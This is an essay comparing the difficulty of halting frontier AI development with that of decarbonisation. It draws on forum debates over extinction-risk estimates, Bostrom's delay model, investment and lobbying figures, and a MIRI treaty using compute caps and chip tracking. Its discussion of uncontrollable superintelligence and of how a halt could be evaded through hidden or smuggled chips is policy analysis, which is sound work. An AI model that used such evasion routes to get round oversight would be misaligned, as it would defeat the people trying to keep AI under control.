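Eevee (2024) posted *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, about a group that campaigns for a pause, on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the replies, Greg Colbourn, who supports a pause, argued that nobody would accept even a 1% chance of death as collateral damage from any other industry. Matrice Jacobine answered that climate change, biodiversity collapse and new pandemics might each carry a 1% risk of global catastrophe. Yet hardly anyone, even among environmentalists, wants an immediate pause on all industry. If a 1% risk does not justify stopping industry, it is unclear why it should justify stopping AI.

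Colbourn replied that the two dangers build up differently. In his view, the mere existence of a superintelligence with the wrong goals corresponds to CO2 staying at a lethal level for long enough to kill. He argued that countries can avoid that much CO2 without stopping all industry today, but that they have to stop developing AGI because a single system could be catastrophic.

The figures for warming support his claim about CO2. The planet warms by about 0.02°C a year, so reaching net zero five years late would add roughly a tenth of a degree, which is harmful but limited. His claim about AI assumes that there is a threshold beyond which people lose control, and that developers may be close to it. Newman accepts that such a threshold could exist but says nobody knows where it lies, so any limit on model size would be arbitrary. He expects most other harms from AI, such as spam, job losses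 and automated crime, to grow gradually, as warming does.

The climate worker is more doubtful about thresholds. Campaigners taught the public to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain in a hurry that they had not lost. The climate worker suspects that there is no clear point at which AI suddenly becomes dangerous. If so, governments could tighten limits on AI gradually, much as they do for emissions. But if there is a threshold and nobody can see it, the case for stopping early is stronger, because developers might cross it without noticing.

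Colbourn could also have challenged the comparison by pointing to the harm each halt would do. An immediate stop to all industry would cut off food, heat and medicine for billions of people, whereas a halt to AI development would not. The fact that few environmentalists want to stop all industry is therefore a weak argument against stopping AI.

His distinction between an event and an accumulation makes a halt look more urgent but no easier. Countries that miss an emissions target can try again, though they will have more warming to cope with. On his account, they could not try again after one developer had built an uncontrollable system.

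### Whether the danger is too speculative to compare

Jacobine also objected that scientists agree about climate change but not about AI. Until they do, Jacobine wrote, copying the climate movement is like holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. Colbourn thought the AI debate was closer to the climate debate of the late 1980s, when the climate scientist James Hansen testified to the United States Senate. Holly Elmore, another participant, argued that people help to create consensus by treating an issue as important and by countering the industry's efforts to obscure it.

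The two also argued over the odds of a runaway AI. Jacobine took two forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, a less than 25% chance that AI would transform the world by the end of the decade and a less than 8% chance that this would lead to a runaway AI. Jacobine multiplied them to get less than 2%, then halved the result, reasoning that enlarging language models might not be enough to produce such an AI.

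Colbourn disputed both forecasts. The first counted AI as transformative only if the world economy grew by 30% in a year, and he thought that people might all be dead before anyone could measure such growth. The second left out the possibility of a permanent dystopia. Including it would raise that forecast from 8% to 27%, and that change alone would raise the product of the two forecasts from 2% to almost 7%. Colbourn's own estimate was a 50% chance of AGI within five years and a 90% chance that it would then bring doom, for a combined 45%.

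Estimates ranging from under 1% to 45% depend mainly on the estimator's judgement. Jacobine pointed out that regulators usually work from statistical averages, which nobody has for AGI. Climate scientists cannot count past catastrophes of the same kind either, but they have measured how much warming a given amount of CO2 causes. No comparable measurement links an AI system's capability to the chance that people lose control of it.

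Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has criticised Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for the same reason. According to the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika, he says that the figure has no basis in science or research and does not become scientific because a scientist says it. He considers such predictions harmful. Huang has a financial interest, since a halt would cut demand for Nvidia's chips, but that does not refute his objection.

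Hinton replied that he uses the number to convey that the danger is serious, even if its exact size is unknown, and not to predict a particular event. He compared it to a bus that nobody would board after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison only partly supports him. A passenger who got the 10% from crash records would know more than one who got it from a worried mechanic, though the mechanic's worry would still be a good reason to keep the bus in the garage until someone had checked the brakes. Rough estimates can likewise justify caution about AI without showing that it is a greater danger than climate change.

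The objection is mainly about whether governments should halt AI, but it also affects how easily they could. Officials who doubt the danger will not ask companies or voters to give anything up to avoid it. Newman says AI is the harder problem partly because it lacks an objective measure and because success is hard to see. People can see a new wind farm, but success in AI safety may just be another year in which nothing terrible happened. However, scientific agreement has not been enough to stop climate change, and a large share of all human CO2 emissions has come since Hansen's testimony.

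### Climate policy as a lesson in building institutions

Other writers borrow methods from climate policy without trying to judge which problem is easier. Newman, writing soon after Hinton left Google, reminded readers that climate change once looked hopeless too. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did when he wrote, oil and car companies opposed any serious action, and nobody could explain how to cut emissions and stay prosperous. Progress came through an untidy mix of subsidies, standards and research grants, as the elegant solution, a carbon price, proved hard to enact.

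Newman was especially interested in the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 American law that set aside hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy. Many of its details came from organisations that had spent years designing policies and earning politicians' trust. He recommends founding such organisations for AI before anyone has settled what they should ask for, since they can start preparing before then.

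Newman's essay lists ways in which AI is the harder problem and ways in which it is the easier one, but doesn't conclude which is harder overall. One item on the easier side is that many AI developers admit the danger, whereas few people in the fossil fuel industry did for most of the climate movement's history. His advice would be much the same whichever problem was harder, but it depends on having enough time. Newman thought that the serious risks lay in the middle and long run, and that demanding an immediate moratorium might be needlessly strident. The first World Climate Conference took place in 1979, 43 years before the Inflation Reduction Act. If Hinton is right that only a year or two remains, institutions that grow at that pace will come too late. Newman allowed for this when he wrote that regulators would have to slow AI down if safety work could not keep up. His patient approach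 may therefore need a slowdown in order to work.

Josephine Schwab, who works on AI governance, argues in an essay for the website Kairos that climate policy is the longest real test of how institutions handle a slow danger to civilisation, and that people working on AI mostly ignore it. A climate worker who read the essay asked what AI researchers should do differently. Schwab agreed that the essay was more a diagnosis than a plan, and suggested requiring AI systems to pass capability thresholds before release. Her model was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which she thinks worked because scientists gave officials specific things to measure. That lesson will be difficult to apply if Newman is right that AI capabilities and risks are hard to measure.

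The climate worker's essay warns against putting all effort into a halt to AI development. For years, climate campaigners treated preparation for a warmer world as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in such preparation a kind of laziness. He had changed his mind by 2008, but by then the places that most needed help preparing had lost years. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, a group that studies AI governance, who argue that controlling which systems companies build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want societies to prepare for advanced AI as well.

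The same writer questions the belief that China would never cooperate, which was part of Hinton's reason for dismissing a pause in 2023. China refused binding climate targets for years and helped wreck the 2009 Copenhagen summit. It now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. This is a good reason not to rule out Chinese cooperation, but it does not show that China would accept a halt to AI, because a halt would not give it a new industry and exports as solar panels did.

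The writer also does not expect a disaster to bring about a halt without campaigning. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to climate action close to the scale of the problem. The philosopher Roman Krznaric thinks rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-to-use ideas at the same time. The writer thinks there are plenty of ideas for AI but still no broad movement, which Barten also thought a halt would need. The extinction argument may not be the best way to build such a movement. When Anthropic asked people about their worries, 64% named job losses, while AI escaping control ranked last at 27%.

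## What each would cost and who would pay

People who argue that a halt would be easier overstate the contrast between rebuilding the world's energy system and merely going without a new technology. Owners have to replace power stations, cars and boilers when they wear out, so they would do much of the spending in some form even without climate policy. Going without more capable AI would hurt investors who have already put hundreds of billions of dollars into it, and might deny people treatments that would have saved their lives.

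### The equipment that burns the fuel

In 2020 governments responded to covid by closing offices, schools and borders, and people gave up much of what they normally did. Yet fossil CO2 emissions fell by only 5.7%, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary of the Global Carbon Project's results by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Emissions later rose to new highs. Giving up activities does little to cut emissions while homes, factories and power grids run on equipment that burns fuel.

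The research group Global Energy Monitor counts more than 2,000 gigawatts of coal-fired power stations, and most of the world's billion or more road vehicles run on petrol or diesel. In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (2019), Tong, Zhang and colleagues estimated the committed emissions of the fossil-fuel equipment that existed in 2018. Such estimates essentially multiply each plant or vehicle's yearly emissions by the number of years it has left.

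Equipment already in use and the power stations that companies were planning or building would together emit about 850 billion tonnes of CO2 over their lifetimes, according to Science News' *CO2 emissions are on track to take us beyond 1.5 degrees*. The planned plants accounted for nearly 200 billion of that, according to ScienceAlert, which leaves roughly 650 billion for equipment already in use. These totals depend heavily on how long owners keep the equipment running, since a coal plant that closes after 20 years instead of 40 emits about half as much. *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* (2023) therefore forecasts a retirement age for each coal unit, whereas earlier work on countries' dependence on coal assumed that every unit would run for 40 years.

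A rough calculation updates the estimate. Fossil emissions are now 38.2 billion tonnes a year. If nobody bought another machine that burns fossil fuel, and the existing ones retired at an even pace over 30 years, emissions would fall in a straight line to zero and total about 570 billion tonnes. That is nearly four times the 150 billion tonnes that remain for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, and somewhat more than the 510 billion that CSIRO gives for 1.7°C. It is well within the 1,035 billion for 2°C, even after adding 30 years of land clearing at the current rate.

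The difficulty of decarbonisation therefore depends on the target. To meet 2°C, owners could mostly wait for their machines to wear out and then replace them with clean ones, but to meet 1.5°C they would have to scrap machines that still work. Tong and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the 1.5°C target left no room for new emitting equipment and required owners to run existing equipment less or retire it early. Companies have continued to build emitting equipment. According to *Large emission mitigation potential from sequencing fossil fuel extraction infrastructure retirement* (2026), China's use of coal grew by 4.5% a year between 2019 and 2024 and its use of gas by 6.5%. However, CSIRO expects Chinese fossil emissions to fall by 0.9% this year.

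The United Nations calculates that greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall 18% below 2025 levels by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040 for warming to return to 1.5°C by the end of the century (ZDFheute, *"Global Carbon Project": Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen*, 2026). The 2030 target alone means cutting emissions by nearly 4% a year. If countries carried out every measure they have planned, emissions would fall by at most 8% by 2030 and 15% by 2035.

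### Investment and extra cost

In *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, expects the world to invest $3.4 trillion in energy in 2026: about $2.2 trillion in renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, efficiency and electrification, and $1.2 trillion in oil, gas and coal. The IEA's 2023 *Net Zero Roadmap* estimated that reaching net zero by 2050 would require about $4.5 trillion a year in clean investment by the early 2030s. That is $2.3 trillion more than the clean investment expected in 2026, a difference of around 2% of the world's annual output.

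This gap overstates the extra cost, because the IEA's *Tracking energy investment* (2026) defines investment as capital spending on assets. That covers nearly the whole cost of a solar farm, since sunlight is free, but it leaves out most of what the owner of a gas-fired power station will pay for gas over the following decades.

An example with invented prices shows the difference. A firm has to replace a worn-out van. A diesel van costs $40,000 and an electric one $46,000, but the electric van saves $1,000 a year in running costs for ten years. Buying the electric van adds $46,000 to the figure for clean investment, but the firm pays only $6,000 extra at the start and ends up $4,000 better off, ignoring interest. If a law made the firm scrap a diesel van with five good years left, it would also lose the value of those five years. Such losses are why a 1.5°C target costs more than a 2°C target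 even when clean machines are cheap.

Investment in clean energy, electrification and efficiency saved the five biggest fuel-importing regions about $260 billion in fossil fuel imports in 2025, according to the IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Clean energy investment saved fuel importers $260 billion in 2025*. The world saved less than that, because part of what importers saved was income lost by exporters. The saving took many years of investment to produce, but much of it will recur each year without being paid for again.

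*A key feedback loop*, a study of electricity infrastructure and metals production, estimates that the energy used to make and install low-carbon power stations and grids would peak at 22 exajoules a year in the 2040s. The energy industry now uses 38 exajoules a year to extract and process fossil fuels. The new equipment lasts for decades, whereas fuel has to be replaced once it is burned.

Interest can change the result, because buyers of clean equipment pay most of the cost at the start. If the firm in the example had to borrow at a high rate, the electric van might never pay for itself. The IEA warns in *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) that the conflict is raising long-term financing costs, which could do most harm to capital-intensive technologies in emerging and developing economies, where borrowing is already expensive. A technology that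 saves money in Germany may therefore not do so in Pakistan. The IEA also says some Asian countries may keep old coal plants open longer to secure their supply.

Decarbonisation has not so far required countries to become poorer. CSIRO reports that 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while they grew, up from 22 in the previous decade. These 40 produce 26% of the world's fossil CO2. Their success is weaker evidence about the later stages, because cutting emissions from aircraft, cement and steel may cost more than replacing coal power. But the extra cost of decarbonisation is much smaller than the trillions of dollars in the investment figures, and it is falling further as clean technology gets cheaper.

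### The money that depends on new models

When Barten called for a postponement in 2020, few investors had much to lose from one. By 2025 the world was investing $580 billion in data centres, more than the $540 billion going into oil supply, according to IEA figures in BritCham Singapore's *CO2 to hit record in 2025* (2025). Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By comparison, the IEA expects the world to invest about $665 billion in renewable power this year. Some of the four companies' spending goes on ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, but AI explains most of the growth.

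A halt to AI development would disrupt the physical industry that supports it. The extent would depend on how much of the data centres' computing goes to developing new models and how much to running existing ones for customers. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, around $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. If that is right, most of OpenAI's computing would have lost its purpose under a halt that year. Companies use many of the same chips for both kinds of work, so OpenAI could have offered the spare capacity to customers, but perhaps not at a price that covered its cost.

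The revenue, by contrast, comes from existing models. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. A month later Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. A halt on development would cut developers' research costs substantially, so it might even improve their cash flow for a while.

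Their shareholders would still suffer, because share prices reflect expected future profits. In September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, 20 times even the higher estimate of its revenue. Investors who pay that much are counting on systems that OpenAI has not yet built. Existing revenue might also shrink if the leading models stopped improving, because rivals below the limit could catch up and compete on price. This would help customers but hurt anyone who had lent money in expectation of future profits.

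Chip suppliers would lose too, since they sell most of their chips for expansion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in one quarter this summer, according to Fortune. After a halt, it would sell chips only to replace old ones and to meet any growth in the use of existing models.

A halt could also damage the wider economy. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in American output in the first half of 2025. He added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half the difference. Large technology companies also make up around a third of the value of the American stock market, so a halt would affect many households through their pensions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists a recession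 and a general loss of hope about the future among the ways a pause could go wrong.

These losses would be quicker to absorb than those from closing fossil plants early. Companies usually write off AI chips over about five or six years, while a coal plant can run for 40. A government that announced a halt several years ahead would leave few working chips without a use, although the buildings and power lines last longer. Advocates who expect AGI within a year or two could not allow that much notice.

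Ending present use would be more disruptive than halting development. Offices, hospitals and software companies would have to reorganise work that they now do with AI, and AI companies would lose their current revenue as well as the future revenue they hope for. Few advocates of a halt propose this, although Aguirre's caps would partly have this effect. The premise that a halt would leave people with nothing to replace is accurate for users, but less so for lenders, shareholders and builders, who have already spent money expecting AI development to continue.

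### Nick Bostrom's price for delay

Bostrom measures the harm of delaying AI development in years of life lost. About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could have prevented all those deaths, a one-year halt would lead to some 62 million deaths, a far greater loss than any estimate of the cost of decarbonisation. He counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

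His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that a system that works as intended will develop medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the system has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

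That result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If success raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk under the same calculation would be 33%. That is still much higher than the 1% that Barten suggested as a possible limit.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. Each year of delay, about one person in 40 dies, but safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

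*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p* is the risk at the start, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. When the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The formula gives a wait of 0.67 years, or 8.1 months, which lowers the risk to about 18.6%. Another year of research would then lower the chance of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a launch would have had about a four in five chance of saving them, so the delay would also lose roughly two points. After that, waiting does more harm than good. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4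 years to fall to the same level.

The answers depend heavily on the assumptions, as some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show. At a discount rate of 3%, people value a year of life about 3% less for each year they have to wait for it.

| Risk removed each year | Discount rate | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
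| 1% | 3% | Launch now | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 75.8 years |
| 10% | None | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 10% | 3% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 15.8 years |

If the starting risk is 50% and research is slow, adding a modest discount rate to Bostrom's model changes the best launch time from immediately to 29 years from now. Discounting does this by removing most of the value of the distant centuries that successful AI would add to people's lives. Someone who thinks the danger is high and progress on safety slow could therefore use the model to argue for a halt that lasts a generation.

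Bostrom prefers a short, late pause because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study. In one version of the model, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI becomes possible, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause in that version is 1.3 years.

In Bostrom's model, old, sick and poor people have the least to lose from a gamble on superintelligence and the least time to wait for it, so he thinks they should usually want it sooner. When governments delay action on climate change, they mostly harm the young and people not yet born. A halt to AI development might therefore require the old to make a sacrifice for the young, at least if the superintelligence would have worked as intended.

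The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks that, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent, developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

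Bostrom notes that the risk in the formula can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple calculation would justify a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Many people who would take a large risk for themselves would refuse to make that exchange on behalf of others.

Bostrom answered some of these criticisms in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. He said the interests of existing people are only one part of a plausible moral view, and not one he would endorse on its own, but he still thought it worth working out what they imply. One critic cited climate policy as proof that governments plan for people who do not exist yet. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on preventing climate change than on amenities for the current population, and that they may even be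 making future people worse off overall by leaving them large debts.

Other readers asked why there is so little room in the main calculation for other ways of lengthening life. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile, and that specialised AI might help produce it, though he thinks this more plausible if AGI is decades away. A halt that left medical AI alone would therefore do less harm than in his main calculation. His model also has death rates drop as soon as AGI is launched. In practice, new treatments would need trials and factories, so many of the people who died during a short halt would have died anyway.

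Even if Bostrom's estimate of the losses from a halt is right, those losses may not make a halt hard to pass. The patients whom a superintelligence would have cured cannot know who they are, and cannot point to a treatment that somebody took away. The same was true of people who died while American regulators barred trials of strep A vaccines, one of Grace's examples. A closed coal mine or a higher heating bill is a much smaller loss, but the people affected know whom to blame.

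### Whether stopping climate change needs AI

If the world needs AI to stop climate change, a halt would also make decarbonisation harder. *Intelligent Decarbonisation*, a book edited by Markus Kraft and Oliver Inderwildi, argues that AI and other digital technologies are the key to curbing CO2 emissions, according to the University of Cambridge. The book also treats a hostile AI as a second existential threat, so its editors want to use the technology while limiting the danger.

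The physicist Johan Hansson disagrees, writing in *Is our embrace of AI naïve* that there is "definitely no need for AI" because people have known the solutions for decades. His list includes phasing out fossil fuels, reversing deforestation and using less energy. He blames short-term profiteering for the failure to act and thinks AI makes it worse. Some of his other remedies, such as weaning the economy off growth, would meet far more resistance than solar panels, and knowing about them does not make them practical. But the main technical remedies are already on sale, and the 40 economies whose emissions are falling have reduced them without AGI.

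The two positions conflict less over a halt than they appear to. The book is about tools that companies can connect to power grids, factories and buildings, for example to match electricity supply with demand. A halt on more capable general systems would leave these tools in place, and developers could keep improving the specialised ones.

A stronger argument for continuing AI development is that a superintelligence might invent something people have not thought of, such as a very cheap way to remove CO2 from the air. Nobody can rule that out, but somebody would still have to build the machines at a scale comparable to the energy system that produced the CO2. Little of the 1.5°C allowance is left, so it would be unwise to postpone known remedies in the hope of a better one.

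AI development adds to the demand for power. The IEA reports that orders for new gas-fired power stations reached a 25-year high in 2025, and that data centres were a significant reason. Strong demand in the United States and the Middle East has also made turbines scarce elsewhere. The new power stations are expected to emit carbon dioxide throughout their operating lives. A halt would help decarbonisation a little by slowing the growth in demand for power.

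### Who would fight each policy

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can defeat a much larger one. If a rule would cost five companies $10 billion each, each has good reason to spend millions fighting it. If the same rule would bring a billion people $100 each, the total benefit is twice the total cost. But hardly anyone will spend a week campaigning for $100, especially if they would get it anyway when others did the work, so the companies will probably be better organised.

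The political scientist James Q. Wilson developed this into a way of classifying policies, which he set out in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He asked whether the costs of a policy fall on many people or a few, and then asked the same about its benefits. The examples here apply his scheme to climate and AI:

| | Many people benefit a little | A few benefit a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Many people pay a little | A petrol tax that slows warming | A subsidy for makers of solar panels |
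| A few people pay a lot | A halt to AI development | A rule that makes power companies buy from wind farms |

A halt spares most households any direct cost, but in Wilson's scheme a policy that costs a few people a lot and benefits everyone else a little has determined opponents and few natural champions. Such policies can still succeed, though they usually need a scandal or a campaigner who can anger the public. Wilson's examples include the American car safety laws of the 1960s, which Ralph Nader helped to bring about by making the public angry with carmakers.

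Decarbonisation has an advantage because politicians can divide it into several types of policy. Fossil fuel companies oppose most of these policies and drivers oppose petrol taxes, but subsidies create solar and battery firms whose owners and workers will lobby to keep the subsidies. A halt to AI development creates few companies with a similar interest in keeping it. Firms that sell safety testing might gain, as might workers who fear that AI will take their jobs, and developers who are behind might welcome a rule that stops the leaders. None of these groups yet has as large a stake in a halt as the leading developers have in continuing.

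Organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying the United States Congress about climate legislation between 2000 and 2016, or about $120 million a year, according to *The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018). Fossil fuel companies, transport companies and utilities outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

AI companies started later and have spent less on lobbying so far. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Much more money has since gone into elections. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs regulation.

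These sums are not directly comparable, because Brulle counted lobbying by hundreds of organisations over 17 years and the AI fund is for election campaigns. They are also weak evidence of how hard the industry would fight a halt, since most AI lobbying has concerned milder rules. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, contrary to Hansson's claim that AI companies want no regulation at all. A company can support rules it expects to meet and still resist a halt that would end its main line of work. More money now goes into data centres than into oil supply, so AI companies could afford to match the fossil fuel lobby if a halt became likely.

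Governments sometimes compensate those who bear concentrated losses. Germany agreed to pay the energy companies RWE and LEAG €4.35 billion for closing their lignite power stations early. Compensation ought to be easier to arrange for a halt, because governments would negotiate with a few companies rather than millions of drivers. But investors value OpenAI alone at several hundred times the German payment, and no government is likely to compensate them in full. A government that ordered a halt would have to impose much of the loss on some of the richest companies in the world. Decarbonisation lets governments offer at least some energy companies a new business in place of the old one.

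## How many developers would have to stop, and whether it could be checked

The claim that only a small number of specialists could build AGI is roughly true of the people who lead the work today. A halt would also have to stop anyone who could take over from them, and that group is larger and harder to count. Most proposals would therefore control chips as well as people, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could probably find the huge data centres that train the leading models, but they would struggle to find a few hundred hidden chips. Whether anyone could check a halt depends largely on how little computing power a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows.

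### Counting the specialists

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a long halt and estimated how many researchers it would affect. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They started by counting the people companies credit on their models. OpenAI credited 470 on GPT-5, Google 1,135 on Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 on Llama 3. Chinese companies credited fewer people, with 199 on DeepSeek's V3, 177 on Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

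These lists come to 2,708 people. Two more American developers, Anthropic and xAI, do not publish comparable lists. After allowing for those two and other capable companies, the MIRI team put the total at about 5,000 researchers. Its 2025 list of developers, which was not meant to be complete, named eight companies, five American and three Chinese.

Only a small number of people may be essential to building frontier models. David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build one with a giant computing budget. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least a basic technical knowledge of the field.

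Which of these numbers matters depends on how long the halt has to last. The MIRI team estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A six-month pause therefore has to restrain the staff of a few companies, while a halt lasting decades also has to restrain people who have not yet entered the field and could learn much of what they need from published papers.

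### Why chips are easier to control than people

Governments cannot take back a published method, and a researcher who objects to a halt can move abroad. In the LessWrong discussion of *Our current big stupid*, one participant argued that it is easier to stop people from manufacturing semiconductors than from learning "ideas that fit on a napkin". The participant pointed out that the science of nuclear weapons is well known, but the difficulty of getting nuclear material prevents people from building them. Limiting chips would also slow research, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that show which ideas work.

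The nuclear comparison is imperfect because weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses and governments can withhold it. A halt that lets people keep using existing AI has to leave millions of AI chips running, so inspectors would have to check what the chips are used for.

New AI chips pass through very few companies. A designer draws up the circuits, and a factory prints them on silicon with a lithography machine, which projects patterns of light. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory.

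| Stage | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Making advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (the first two) and United States |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |

TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. Most AI chips come from one family of its manufacturing processes, which probably only two or three of its plants can run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that inspectors could therefore track every new AI chip, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. (Barten also proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.) They also think that a factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to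 build in secret.

China is a partial exception, since it is developing its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips. Taiwan poses a different problem, because Beijing claims the island and many governments do not recognise it as a state. The MIRI team suggests following the model of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

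There are few chip companies, but they employ many people. Ten of the main hardware companies have about 900,000 employees, although only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. Inspectors could watch the factories instead of following each employee.

Controlling the factories does nothing about chips they have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The MIRI team thinks smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China, despite American export controls.

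### Limiting computation instead of defining AGI

The MIRI treaty treats any unauthorised training above a certain size as an attempt to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It uses size because no inspector could safely test for that capability. A ban on research that leads to AGI would not work, because nobody knows which research does, and a ban on only those systems that turn out to be dangerous would apply too late.

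The MIRI team would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Training compute serves as a stand-in because it can be calculated in advance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium of this kind. Aguirre would also enforce the caps through security features built into chips, like those in modern phones.

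Dividing a limit by 3.5 × 10²¹ gives the approximate number of H100 chips that would reach it in 100 days. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. It spends some of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and 100,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶. The prices below assume that 16 H100s cost $500,000, as they did in 2025.

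| Limit (operations) | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Price of the chips | What the limit would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $900 million | Only the very largest training runs |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | $90 million | Also GPT-4 (2023), by outside estimates |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | $9 million | Also DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B |
| 10²² | 3 | $90,000 | Also GPT-3 (2020) |

A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days and 10²⁴ in about seven hours. With a limit of 10²⁶, regulators would have to watch only companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas with a limit of 10²⁴ they would have to watch anyone with $9 million, which includes many universities and medium-sized businesses. The claim that only a few developers would have to stop is therefore much more accurate for a high limit than for a low one.

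The 290 chips are not a firm minimum either, because developers can also train models in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast. The MIRI team assumes developers do this and keep their chips busier, so each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. On that assumption, 117 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in 100 days.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each. The weights of many of these models are public, so governments can no longer prevent people from running them. Governments could at most prevent people from training them much further. The MIRI treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training, which 29 chips would reach in 100 days. Neither limit would stop someone from getting better results from an old model by changing the instructions they give it.

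### How the MIRI treaty would work

Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council and could later admit other countries. Each would have a veto. A technical body would keep registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

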